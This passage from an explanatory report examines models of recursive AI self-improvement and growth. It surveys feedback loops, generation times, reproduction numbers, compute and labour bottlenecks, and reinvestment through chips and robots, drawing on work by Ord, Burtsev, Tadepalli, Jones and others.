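- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit

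Ord calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps, and the second the boundlessness condition. Both must hold. The boundlessness condition is easy to meet, because adding 1 on every pass is enough, so most of the difficulty is in shortening the passes.

Ord illustrates this with a simplified version of an argument by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Computing speeds have long doubled at regular intervals, a trend known as Moore's law. Suppose AI systems take over the work of continuing this trend, and the first doubling takes two years. These systems then run on chips that are twice as fast, so the next doubling takes them only one year, the one after that half a year, then a quarter. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take a total of 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

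The original calculation, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), assumes that the cost of computing halves every four years, and every two years once the AI research community is as large as the human one. When growth becomes infinite then depends on spending. If a year's budget buys, at starting prices, computing power equivalent to the whole human community of computer scientists, it takes 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5. Solomonoff did not expect growth to actually become infinite, but thought the research community was very likely to grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years.

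In Ord's version, the tenth doubling would take a day and a half and the twentieth two minutes. Nobody can design and manufacture a new generation of chips in two minutes. If every doubling took at least three months, speed would reach 32 times its starting level after four years instead of becoming infinite. It would then grow exponentially, 16-fold a year. Any other minimum generation time would also keep speed finite.

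A can stay finite at every date even if the time per pass shrinks toward zero. If the passes take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total duration grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite, however much each pass adds. If the nth pass instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is very slightly less, A becomes infinite after about 101 years, even if the nth pass adds only 1/n.

These two cases also show a weakness in using the theorem to judge danger. Ord pairs the first sequence of passes with a loop that multiplies A by 2 to the power A each time. Starting from 1, A would be a 620-digit number after little more than two years. In the second case, A would still be below 500 a year before it became infinite. For practical purposes, the first loop is far more alarming, even though it never reaches infinity. Ord notes that AI feedback could be dangerous even if it only made progress ten times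 faster. The theorem is most useful for identifying which quantity to watch.

### Generation time and doubling time

That quantity is easy to confuse with doubling time, which many studies of AI progress report. The two are related by:

doubling time = generation time ÷ log₂(factor by which one pass multiplies A)

A loop that doubles A every second and a loop that quadruples it every two seconds both have a doubling time of one second, but the first completes twice as many passes in the same period. Doubling time can also fall while generation time stays the same. In the table above, the doubling time of the loop with a growing factor and yearly passes falls from about 20 months in the first year to 25 days in the seventh. A shrinking doubling time is a sign of super-exponential growth, but you need the generation time to tell whether growth could approach infinity.

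Even a measure that becomes infinite may not describe unlimited intelligence. Ord's example is the average time an AI system works before making a mistake, which becomes infinite once the system is 100% reliable on the tasks being measured. He makes a similar point about METR's time horizon, and doubts that progress on such measures would quickly shorten generation times.

### Stages that resist shortening

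AI feedback runs through many loops at once, and Ord expects their durations to differ enormously. By order-of-magnitude estimates, designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to print the most advanced chips, takes decades. Improving pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months, and an AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software that connects a model to tools and memory, in seconds.

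Ord doubts that the very fast loops can overcome the limits set by the slow ones, because each fast loop improves only a small part of the system. An AI that repeatedly redesigns its scaffold will probably find some improvements and then run out, since the model inside has not changed. This is a reasonable guess, but much of his case against unlimited acceleration depends on it.

Adding researchers, whether human or artificial, cannot shorten every stage of a cycle. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many of today's engineers work on it, the factory's productivity will not double in the next ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in several rounds. AI training is similar, since many of its computations have to wait for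 the results of earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at the same time, but shortening each experiment requires better technology, such as faster chips.

Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, adds that researchers must divide up their work and learn from one another's results. Only a limited number can do this usefully at any one time, though better tools raise that number. If it grows more slowly than the supply of AI researchers but faster than technology itself, growth still explodes, but later. If it grows just fast enough to support exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate once, but the rate does not keep climbing. Trammell does not estimate which case applies. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and measuring where extra agents stop helping.

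When AI speeds up only some stages of a cycle, the slower stages come to dominate its length. Suppose a six-month cycle has two months of design and coding, one of experiments, two of training, and one of testing and deployment. Making design and coding ten times faster would shorten the cycle to 4.2 months, making it about 1.4 times faster overall. Another tenfold speed-up of the same work would make little difference, because the other stages would still take four months.

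The months in that example are invented, and public release dates are a poor guide to the real durations. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET, says that companies often use new models for their own AI research before releasing them. A gain can therefore feed back into research well before the public sees the model. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) described design cycles as getting shorter, but measuring how much the loop has sped up would require actual durations for training runs, experiments and chip production. Ord proposes that governments consider requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training by trial and error.

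If AI research reaches a minimum generation time, Ord thinks growth could pass through several phases. It would start exponential, at a rate set by human researchers. As automation shortened the cycle, the growth rate would rise, making growth super-exponential. Once the cycle could get no shorter, growth would be exponential again at a much higher rate, provided each pass still multiplied capability by a constant factor. Eventually it would level off.

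### Continuous progress with a delay

Ord's separate steps are a simplification, because real laboratories start on the next generation before finishing the current one. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead models a fully automated laboratory in which progress is continuous but the help from AI arrives after a delay. In its equation, the difficulty of new ideas depends on today's technology, but the research workforce depends on the technology of some months ago.

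They prove that any fixed delay, however short, prevents infinite growth at a finite date. In their example, the return to research is about 1.39, and without a delay A reaches infinity after about 17 months. With a three-month delay it never does, but in the long run its logarithm doubles roughly every 6.4 months. At that pace, a system that has grown 100-fold would reach 10,000-fold about six months later and 100 million-fold six months after that. The proof does not cover systems that also have an instantaneous feedback channel, so it does not settle what happens with very fast loops.

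### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a delay to ask a different question: does a small extra gain in capability grow or fade over successive cycles? He measures capability, x, by how cheaply AI can complete a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. The scale is logarithmic, so equal steps are equal percentage savings. With b for the baseline productivity of research (Burtsev writes r) and τ for the delay, his model is:

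rate of change of x = b × f(x now) × e^Φ(x at time τ ago)

The function f describes how productive research is at the current frontier, and it falls as the easier improvements run out. The last factor is the boost from AI, which depends on how capable AI was one delay ago. Three quantities then decide what happens to an extra gain:

- The recursive gain, a, is how much a step in capability would raise research productivity if all of the help got through.
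- The operational closure, χ, is the fraction that does get through review, training and deployment into the next system.
- The hardening of the frontier, σ, is how much the same step lowers the productivity of further research.

Their combination is the reproduction number:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

R is like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. An extra gain grows from cycle to cycle if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1.

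Suppose one step in capability would raise research productivity by 6%, but the gain is only 3% because staff cannot check AI-written experiments fast enough. If the same step makes further progress 4% harder, the ratio R is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. A laboratory that pulled ahead through a lucky breakthrough would gradually lose its lead, because the harder problems would slow its research more than its better AI sped it up. If checking kept pace, R would be 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, and the lead would grow with the same model.

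The threshold is the same as for loop strength. In the earlier model's terms, the realized gain is the core loop and the hardening is 1 minus the self-feedback. A core loop of 0.4 and a self-feedback of 0.4 give R = 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67. For a fully automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, R is the return to research. Baseline productivity does not appear in R, so more staff or chips can speed up progress without pushing the loop over the threshold.

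The delay also doesn't affect whether R is above 1. It limits the growth rate of an extra gain to ln R ÷ τ, or a factor of R per delay. With R at 1.5 and a half-year delay, the limit is 125% a year. At a moderate pace of research (one at which speed times hardening equals 1 a year), the extra gain would grow by 34% a year. Ten times the pace would raise this to 97%, and a hundred times to 121%. Cutting the delay from six months to three would raise the limit to about 400% a year. Once research is very fast, a shorter cycle speeds up a laboratory's feedback far more than a larger budget does. Li and colleagues' long-run result has the same form, with the logarithm of A multiplied by the return to research in each delay.

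### Falling back below the threshold

Amplification may not last. In Burtsev's main scenarios, research approaches a finite frontier, the most that the current approach to AI can achieve. He assumes that research productivity is proportional to the square of the remaining distance, so it falls to a quarter of its starting value halfway to the frontier. Hardening grows without limit near the frontier, so R must eventually fall below 1 unless the realized gain also grows without limit.

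The table shows four of his scenarios and a baseline without feedback. He calls the halfway point artificial general intelligence and the 80% point artificial superintelligence. The highest value of R follows from his formula.

| Recursive gain a | Highest R | Years to 50% of the frontier | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
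| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

With a gain of 3, R is above 1 only from about 11% to 30% of the way to the frontier. This short episode doesn't resemble an explosion, but the system still reaches the 80% mark 71 years earlier than it would without feedback. Even with the weakest loop, where R never comes close to 1, the system gets there 22 years earlier. A new kind of model or training method could move the frontier outward, raise R again and start another episode.

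The years are not forecasts. Burtsev chose the 24-year baseline to match surveys of expert opinion, and the half-year delay because it seemed plausible. He placed the 50% and 80% marks himself. He has no direct estimates of the recursive gain, the shape of the frontier, or how quickly closure rises with capability. Ord's theorem needs fewer assumptions, but he doesn't measure generation times or how far they could fall. Both explain how a delay would matter, but neither establishes how much it matters now.

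### Several laboratories together

An improvement made in one laboratory can also help others, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. Two laboratories can therefore amplify gains together even if neither would do so alone. Suppose each has an R of 0.7, so its gains would fade without the other, and each unit of gain in one also produces 0.4 units in the other. One unit in the first laboratory then produces 0.7 units there and 0.4 in the second, a total of 1.1. The next round produces 1.21.

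Each laboratory has to help the other. If the second learned from the first but gave nothing back, every gain would eventually fade in both. For any number of laboratories, Burtsev puts these transfers in a table, or matrix, and calculates its spectral radius, the factor by which gains multiply per round in the long run. The group passes the threshold when that factor exceeds 1. He proves this only for the case without delays.

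Burtsev also simulates a group of three laboratories that share freely and another that shares little. The sharing group invests 20% less effort and has a longer delay (0.5 years instead of 0.3), but it still moves from the 50% mark to the 80% mark in 2.8 years, while the other group takes 6.1. Burtsev chose the strength of every transfer, so the simulation shows that sharing can outweigh effort and speed, but not that it does so among today's laboratories.

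## Limits from human work, computing power and ceilings

The main argument against lasting compounding is that a feedback loop cannot supply everything it needs. It has four steps:

1. Producing more automation takes several inputs, such as code, research judgement, experiments, chips and data.
2. AI systems supply some of these in growing abundance, but not all of them.
3. The abundant inputs cannot take the place of the scarce ones.
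4. The scarce inputs therefore set the pace, however fast the others grow.

In economics, a bottleneck is a scarce input that nothing else can replace. Almost everyone agrees that AI research needs several inputs and that AI does not yet supply all of them. They disagree about how well the abundant inputs can replace the scarce ones, and how quickly AI will take over the work that humans still do.

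### Instant machines and a fivefold limit

If a research project takes ten weeks and AI can do eight weeks of the work (80%), people still have to do the other two. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would take two weeks, so research would go at most five times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Going any faster would require AI to take over some of the remaining two weeks of work, because its own part already takes no time. The limit would rise to ten times if AI did 90% of the work, 20 times at 95%, and 100 times at 99%.

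A fivefold speed-up happens only once. In Jones's model, a fixed staff whose ideas get harder to find at the rate β = 1 adds the same amount of technology each year. With instant machines, the same staff would add up to five times as much each year, so growth would be steeper but still linear. If the staff grew by 4% a year, growth would speed up for a while and then return to its old exponential rate. With a return to research of 1, technology would end up five times as advanced as without the speed-up.

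### How easily one input replaces another

The fivefold limit assumes that every project needs two weeks of human work. Researchers can often replace some of that work with computing. If running code costs almost nothing, a team can test fifty variants instead of asking its best engineer which one is likely to work.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures this flexibility. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing producer raises the ratio of one input to another when the relative price of the first falls by 1%. It is a different quantity from the elasticities that make up loop strength. At σ = 0, producers use the inputs in a fixed ratio. Taxis and taxi drivers come close to this, since a second taxi is no use to a single driver. Between 0 and 1, producers buy more of an input as it gets cheaper, but the scarce input takes up a growing share of their costs. Economists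 call such inputs complements. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of the cheap one can make up for a shortage of the other.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula for the most research that a fixed staff could do if AI did all the automated tasks in unlimited quantity. Compared with people working alone, the limit is:

(1 ÷ share of tasks left to people)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

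The table applies this formula to different values of σ.

| Elasticity of substitution σ | AI does 50% of tasks | AI does 80% | AI does 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 5 times | 20 times |
| 0.5 | 4 | 25 | 400 |
| 0.61 | 6 | 62 | about 2,200 |
| 0.83 | 59 | about 13,000 | about 45 million |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The first row is Amdahl's law again. Tadepalli's central value is 0.61, which he takes from an economic model by Epoch AI, and 0.83 is the top of his range. Every value below 1 gives a finite limit, so a fixed set of human tasks eventually stops acceleration. But a limit of 13,000 times today's research effort would hardly matter for years, whereas a limit of five times could matter very soon. Ruling out a long acceleration therefore requires showing that σ is well below 1, not just that human and machine work are complements.

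### Researchers and experiments

Computing power could also be a bottleneck, because AI research needs it for experiments. A laboratory with a million AI researchers could still run only the experiments its chips allow. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made a first attempt to estimate σ for researchers' labour and experimental computing power. They used 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

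Their method infers σ from how the firms responded to prices. Over that decade, computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries. If computing power per employee rises by more than 1% when its relative price falls by 1%, σ is above 1. The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, AI researchers could substitute for experimental computing power fairly easily.

Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation with experiments in place of raw computing power. A method that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, so a laboratory may have to test its ideas at close to the size of its best models, and those models kept growing. They calculated the number of near-frontier experiments a firm can run by dividing research computing power by training computing power. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically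 indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and experiments are needed in a fixed ratio, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The same history can support both results. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models come to need 100 times as much of it, so that a full-size experiment costs ten times as much as before. Suppose also that the firms spend a growing share of their budgets on computing. If computing is measured in raw power, its price has fallen and the firms are spending more on it, as buyers do with a substitute. If it is measured in experiments, the price has risen, and the same spending looks like that of buyers who cannot replace what they are buying.

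Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two calculations. The one with raw computing power uses better data, but accounting for the size of training runs changed the answer, which should not have happened if that calculation were right.

Neither number deserves much weight. For research computing power, Whitfill and Wu relied on a single press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every firm in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the −0.10 badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development computing and final training runs took 10%. The 2.58 dropped to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line, when Whitfill and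 Wu calculated computing prices differently, although they describe the results as qualitatively similar.

They show that if σ is below 1, a laboratory with fixed chips can have an intelligence explosion only if the self-feedback is above 1 by itself. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off the explosion without any help from AI. Better software might ease this limit by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. A laboratory that halves the computing power needed for training can run twice as many experiments of a given size. This helps only if experiments of that size remain informative. If they have to grow along with the best models, the number of useful experiments stays the same.

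The evidence on this bottleneck is mixed, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. The paper notes that small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, but that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales and may get better at it.

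A bottleneck of this kind can also allow a large speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) calculates that if σ = 0.83, unlimited AI researchers with no extra computing power would make software progress about 30 times as fast, so a year's progress would take about 12 days. One commenter on the post objected that the ratio of researchers to computing power has already varied by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this pretty compelling as a criticism of the simple formula, but less so if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments.

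Taken literally, the −0.10 estimate is also hard to reconcile with the record of algorithmic progress. If the number of experiments never changed and researchers couldn't replace them, a decade of hiring would have achieved nothing, and progress should have slowed. But standard estimates show algorithmic efficiency roughly tripling every year throughout that decade. Either the −0.10 estimate is wrong, or something other than research effort was raising efficiency.

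### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

That something may have been the growth of computing power itself. According to a widely used estimate, language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this gain by measuring individual innovations. They trained small models, removed one innovation at a time, and measured how much more computing power the model then needed to perform equally well. Together, the innovations they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate gains. Adding published estimates for innovations they had not tested still left the total below 100-fold.

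Most of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues varied the amount of computing power. From 2017, AI developers replaced LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, with transformers, the design behind today's language models. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating the trend to 2023 training budgets gives 352 times. Dividing computing power better between larger models and more training data gives a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could reconstruct.

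A laboratory that adopted transformers once and then bought more chips every year would measure rising algorithmic efficiency every year, even if it invented nothing. In one example, a series of increasingly large transformers of a recent type gains 63% a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs, but nothing compared with ordinary transformers.

This matters for the software loop because the usual calculations assume that research would keep producing efficiency gains on a fixed stock of chips. If growth in computing power caused part of the past gains, the return to research is lower than it looks. For small models, the estimated efficiency growth in this work is only 1.5-fold a year. Replacing the tripling in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration with that figure would lower the return to research from 1 to 0.37 and the loop product from 0.56 to 0.21. This is probably too pessimistic, since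 a laboratory that stopped buying chips would still have today's large stock, which new inventions could make use of.

The reconstruction also extrapolates far beyond its experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), thousands of times fewer than the largest models of 2023. It leaves out later gains from reinforcement learning and relies on other people's estimates for improvements in training data. Even so, it gives some support to the pessimistic result about experiments, because an innovation that helps mainly in large models is easy to overlook in small tests. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, slower growth in computing power would also slow the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Progress could remain exponential, but at a lower rate.

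### Improvements within reach

Even with plenty of chips, AI may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to a person and a robot picking apples from the same tree. The robot is cheap and quick, but it reaches only the lower branches. Let λ be the share of apples within its reach, h the amount of searching people have done and a the amount robots have done. Then:

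apples remaining = λ × e^−(h + a) + (1 − λ) × e^−h

Suppose that AI agents can reach half of all possible improvements to a program and search ten times as fast per dollar as people. By the time people alone would have found 10% of the improvements, agents would have found 32% for the same money. With ten times that budget, people would have found 63%, while agents would have reached their limit of 50%. A sensible laboratory would use agents first and go back to people once the agents had found nearly all the improvements they could reach. The agents would give the laboratory a head start, but each further dollar of human work would then find the same percentage of the remaining improvements as it did before the agents arrived.

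Running an agent twice doesn't produce the work of two engineers, because the second run searches the same branches. Cunningham and Shetty equate what an agent could do in March 2026 with about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. By either estimate, a laboratory can't get a year of research by adding up many such runs.

The evidence includes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Two of the improvements AI systems contributed saved about 1% each, whereas Muon, a training method people invented, saved 21%. In another test, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on code he had already tuned by hand. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together made training about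 11% faster. Karpathy considered the gains real, but not yet groundbreaking research.

These results describe agents from early 2026 and earlier, and better agents can reach higher branches. Whether that leads to compounding depends on how many apples each higher branch holds. Without human help, progress in the model sustains itself only if:

f(λ) × β > 1

Here f(λ) is the density of apples at the agents' current reach, and β is how much each apple adds to the next generation's reach. As with Burtsev's reproduction number, gains shrink from one generation to the next if β × f(λ) is below 1. If it is above 1, gains grow until the agents reach a sparser part of the tree.

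Nobody has measured f or β. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, where testing an idea takes little computing power, and worse at improving pretraining, where it takes a long run and much more computing power. The model implies that progress jumps after each release and slows in between. If releases were frequent, the jumps would merge into a smooth curve that could easily be mistaken for exponential growth.

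### Growth spurts

Uneven progress can also make the whole loop accelerate for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Suppose that an AI system depends on two processes whose computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A follows from:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Each fraction is a cost, because doubling a process's efficiency halves its cost. In the table, the second process initially accounts for 90% of the cost, and AI improves only that process.

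| Improvement in A₂ | Overall efficiency | Second process's share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 90% |
| 2-fold | 1.8 | 82% |
| 4-fold | 3.1 | 69% |
| 10-fold | 5.3 | 47% |
| 100-fold | 9.2 | 8% |
| Unlimited | 10 | 0% |

The share of cost is also the elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to A₂. At the start, a 1% improvement in A₂ raises overall efficiency by 0.9%. After a 100-fold improvement, another 1% raises it by only 0.08%. As AI gets better at its part of the job, further improvements there add less to overall efficiency, so the feedback loop weakens.

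Acceleration can end long before efficiency reaches its limit. Suppose that A₂ has a self-feedback of 0.4, and that the path from overall efficiency through AI capability to further improvements in A₂ has a strength of 0.9. Growth in overall efficiency then accelerates only until efficiency has risen by about 58%. At that point the second process still accounts for 84% of the cost, and a further sixfold gain in efficiency is possible, but the percentage growth rate will fall.

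If A₂ grows by a constant percentage while A₁ stays fixed, overall efficiency follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of ten. If people also improve A₁ by 10% a year, overall efficiency has no fixed ceiling, and its growth eventually slows to 10% a year rather than stopping.

A process may also have a ceiling. If a kernel (a small program that runs calculations on a chip) is already 50% efficient, even a perfect AI engineer can at most double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still have far to go. Burtsev's finite frontier applies the same idea to all of AI research. But progress can be very rapid before it reaches a distant ceiling. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes that such an explosion would eventually end, but gives a probability of about 60% that it would first compress more than three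 years of AI progress into less than one year.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Acceleration could also be confined to the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones need to improve for the research loop to keep going. Broad capabilities accelerate only if:

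loop strength + change in pass-through > 1

The pass-through is the percentage gain in broad capabilities from a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency. The formula adds loop strength to the percentage change in the pass-through for each 1% rise in efficiency. If loop strength is 1.2 and the pass-through shrinks by 0.3% for each 1% rise, the total is 0.9. Algorithms would then improve at an accelerating rate, while broad capabilities grew ever more slowly in percentage terms.

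A shortage of data could cause such a split. Chan and colleagues report that, on current trends, the internet will not supply new data fast enough after 2028 for AI to keep improving even at today's pace. In mathematics and coding, AI systems can get around this by making many attempts and learning from the ones that succeed. AI research suits this approach because an agent can change some code and quickly find out whether a model trains faster. In biology, testing an idea may require a slow, costly real-world experiment. Automation in AI laboratories could therefore compound for some time without a similar rise elsewhere.

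### Weak links in the wider economy

Computing has already seen an enormous gain of this uneven kind. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones, the economist behind the research model above, as saying that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet the US economy has kept growing at about 2% a year. Jones explains this by comparing production to a chain whose weakest links limit the whole. Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. On this view, economic growth will speed up only if machines take over the vast majority of the weak links.

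Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a model of the US economy with σ below 1. They find that within individual tasks, the productivity of machines and other capital has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of labour. Automating a task therefore saves labour once and also makes productivity in that task grow faster afterwards. Automation accounts for about half of past growth, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti. That estimate depends on the assumption, stated in their slides, that newly automated tasks are on average the ones with the highest labour costs.

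Their simulations of the future vary widely. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites results in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario, economic growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor himself expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come sooner. Weak links in this model can thus delay an explosion by generations without ruling it out.

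Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, call the mechanism "endogenous dampening". Each further 1% increase in the number of AI workers adds less to output, because the tasks left to people limit total output. They agree that these bottlenecks are important but argue that automating new tasks fast enough can offset the dampening.

If tasks are needed in fixed proportions and people still do 20% of them, output can rise at most fivefold. If AI then takes over half of the remaining human tasks each year, that limit rises to ten, 20 and 40 times. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5, the limit quadruples each year. Output can keep growing exponentially under a limit that also grows exponentially, and there may be room for growth to accelerate. Jones and Tonetti's argument is strongest if the last human tasks are hard to automate,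 but Chan and colleagues note that there is no empirical data on which tasks those will be.

Tadepalli tries to measure whether automation is fast enough inside AI research. He objects to the standard model because it treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, so that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that one unit of computing power supplies on those tasks. With fixed staff and chips, growth accelerates indefinitely only if both of these ratios are above 1:

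efficiency return = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research inputs

capability return = rate at which the human share shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research inputs)

The tasks done by humans become the bottleneck if only efficiency improves, whereas if only capability improves, the laboratory spreads the same size of AI workforce over more and more tasks.

To estimate how fast the human share shrinks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. His central estimates are 3.45 for the capability return and 1.07 for the efficiency return. He also ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. In 49%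 of them, both returns exceeded 1, and in another 37%, only the capability return did. He stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion.

On these numbers, the supply of AI labour is a more likely bottleneck than the tasks left to people. But the capability return generously assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon, and that METR's tests reflect real research. OpenAI's records of real research tasks, which Naam used, showed no clear improvement over the first seven months of 2026. The model also assumes that the human share of tasks keeps shrinking toward zero. If 2% of tasks always required people, research effort could rise at most 50-fold with tasks in fixed proportions, or about 23,000-fold with Tadepalli's σ of 0.61.

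Tadepalli's estimate of the efficiency return has the problem described earlier for estimates based on counting researchers, because he measures growth in research inputs by growth in laboratory staff, about 2.4-fold a year. If inputs triple each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the efficiency return falls from 1.07 to 0.84, below the threshold. His model also leaves out computing power for experiments and training, so a laboratory could meet both of his conditions and still not have enough chips to test its ideas.

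## Reinvestment through revenue, chips and robots

A laboratory that runs out of chips can buy more if its AI systems earn money, and robots can help to build the factories that make chips and more robots. These loops can keep going without new ideas. They grow by copying, and one formula gives their speed:

growth rate = share of output reinvested × output per unit of capacity − wear

A hypothetical factory has 100 robots that can build more robots. In a year, each robot does enough work to build half a robot, and a tenth of the robots wear out. If the owner puts all the work into new robots, the factory gains 50 and loses ten, so it grows by 40% a year and doubles in about two years. If half the work goes into goods for sale, the factory builds only 25 robots, grows by 15% a year and takes about five years to double. If 80% goes into goods, the new robots only replace the worn-out ones,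 and the factory stops growing even though each robot is as productive as before.

The US economy is not far from that last case. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. He attributes this to a shortage of workers, because there is little gain in building factories that can't be staffed. If factories could also produce their own workers, reinvesting far more would start to make sense.

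The size of the factory does not appear in the formula. Twice as many robots do twice as much work, so the exponent p in the power-law equation is 1 and growth is exactly exponential. Copying is probably the most natural reason for p to equal 1, but it requires doubling everything the factory uses.

### One part made by people

Suppose every new robot needs a gearbox that only people can make. People make 50 gearboxes in the first year and 3% more each year after that, because their workforce grows slowly. The robots do all the other work, and all of that work goes into building more robots.

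| Year | Robots, if robots make every part | Robots, if people make the gearboxes | Growth that year with human-made gearboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 140 | 40% |
| 2 | 196 | 178 | 27% |
| 5 | 538 | 278 | 13% |
| 10 | 2,893 | 418 | 7% |
| 20 | about 84,000 | 660 | 4% |

The growth rate drifts down toward 3%, the rate at which people increase gearbox production. Making the robots ten times as productive would not change the third column, because the supply of gearboxes would still limit production. In the first year, though, the two factories look identical, so you can't tell from early growth whether a part like this is missing.

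Binder rightly replies that automation frees people from their other jobs, so they can make gearboxes. If people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers. The same arithmetic limits partly automated research, but Binder is more optimistic because he expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by the time the economy is 20 times as large. If it hasn't, the economy will then grow only as fast as the workforce.

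### Research sectors that help and finance one another

Copying machines has a larger effect when the machines also improve. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors, such as AI algorithms and computing hardware, alongside the production of ordinary goods. Two kinds of feedback connect them. In the technological loop, progress in one sector makes research in another more productive. For example, better AI helps design chips, and better chips run more AI. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research and computing power. Growth becomes explosive (super-exponential) if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

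Two sectors are enough to see how this works. Suppose a 1% rise in the level of software technology speeds up further software progress by 0.6%, and hardware has the same effect on itself. Alone, each would slow down. Now suppose that 1% better hardware also speeds up software progress by 0.8%, and 1% better software speeds up hardware progress by 0.3%. The combined strength is the sectors' own effect plus the square root of the two cross-effects multiplied together:

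0.6 + √(0.8 × 0.3) = 1.09

The total is above 1, so both sectors accelerate. If software did not help hardware, the product under the root would be zero and the total would fall back to 0.6, however much hardware helped software. With more than two sectors, the total is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, the same kind of number that Burtsev uses for groups of laboratories.

Cunningham and colleagues apply this result to AI and money. Their condition for acceleration has three parts:

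software loop + training purchases + research purchases > 1

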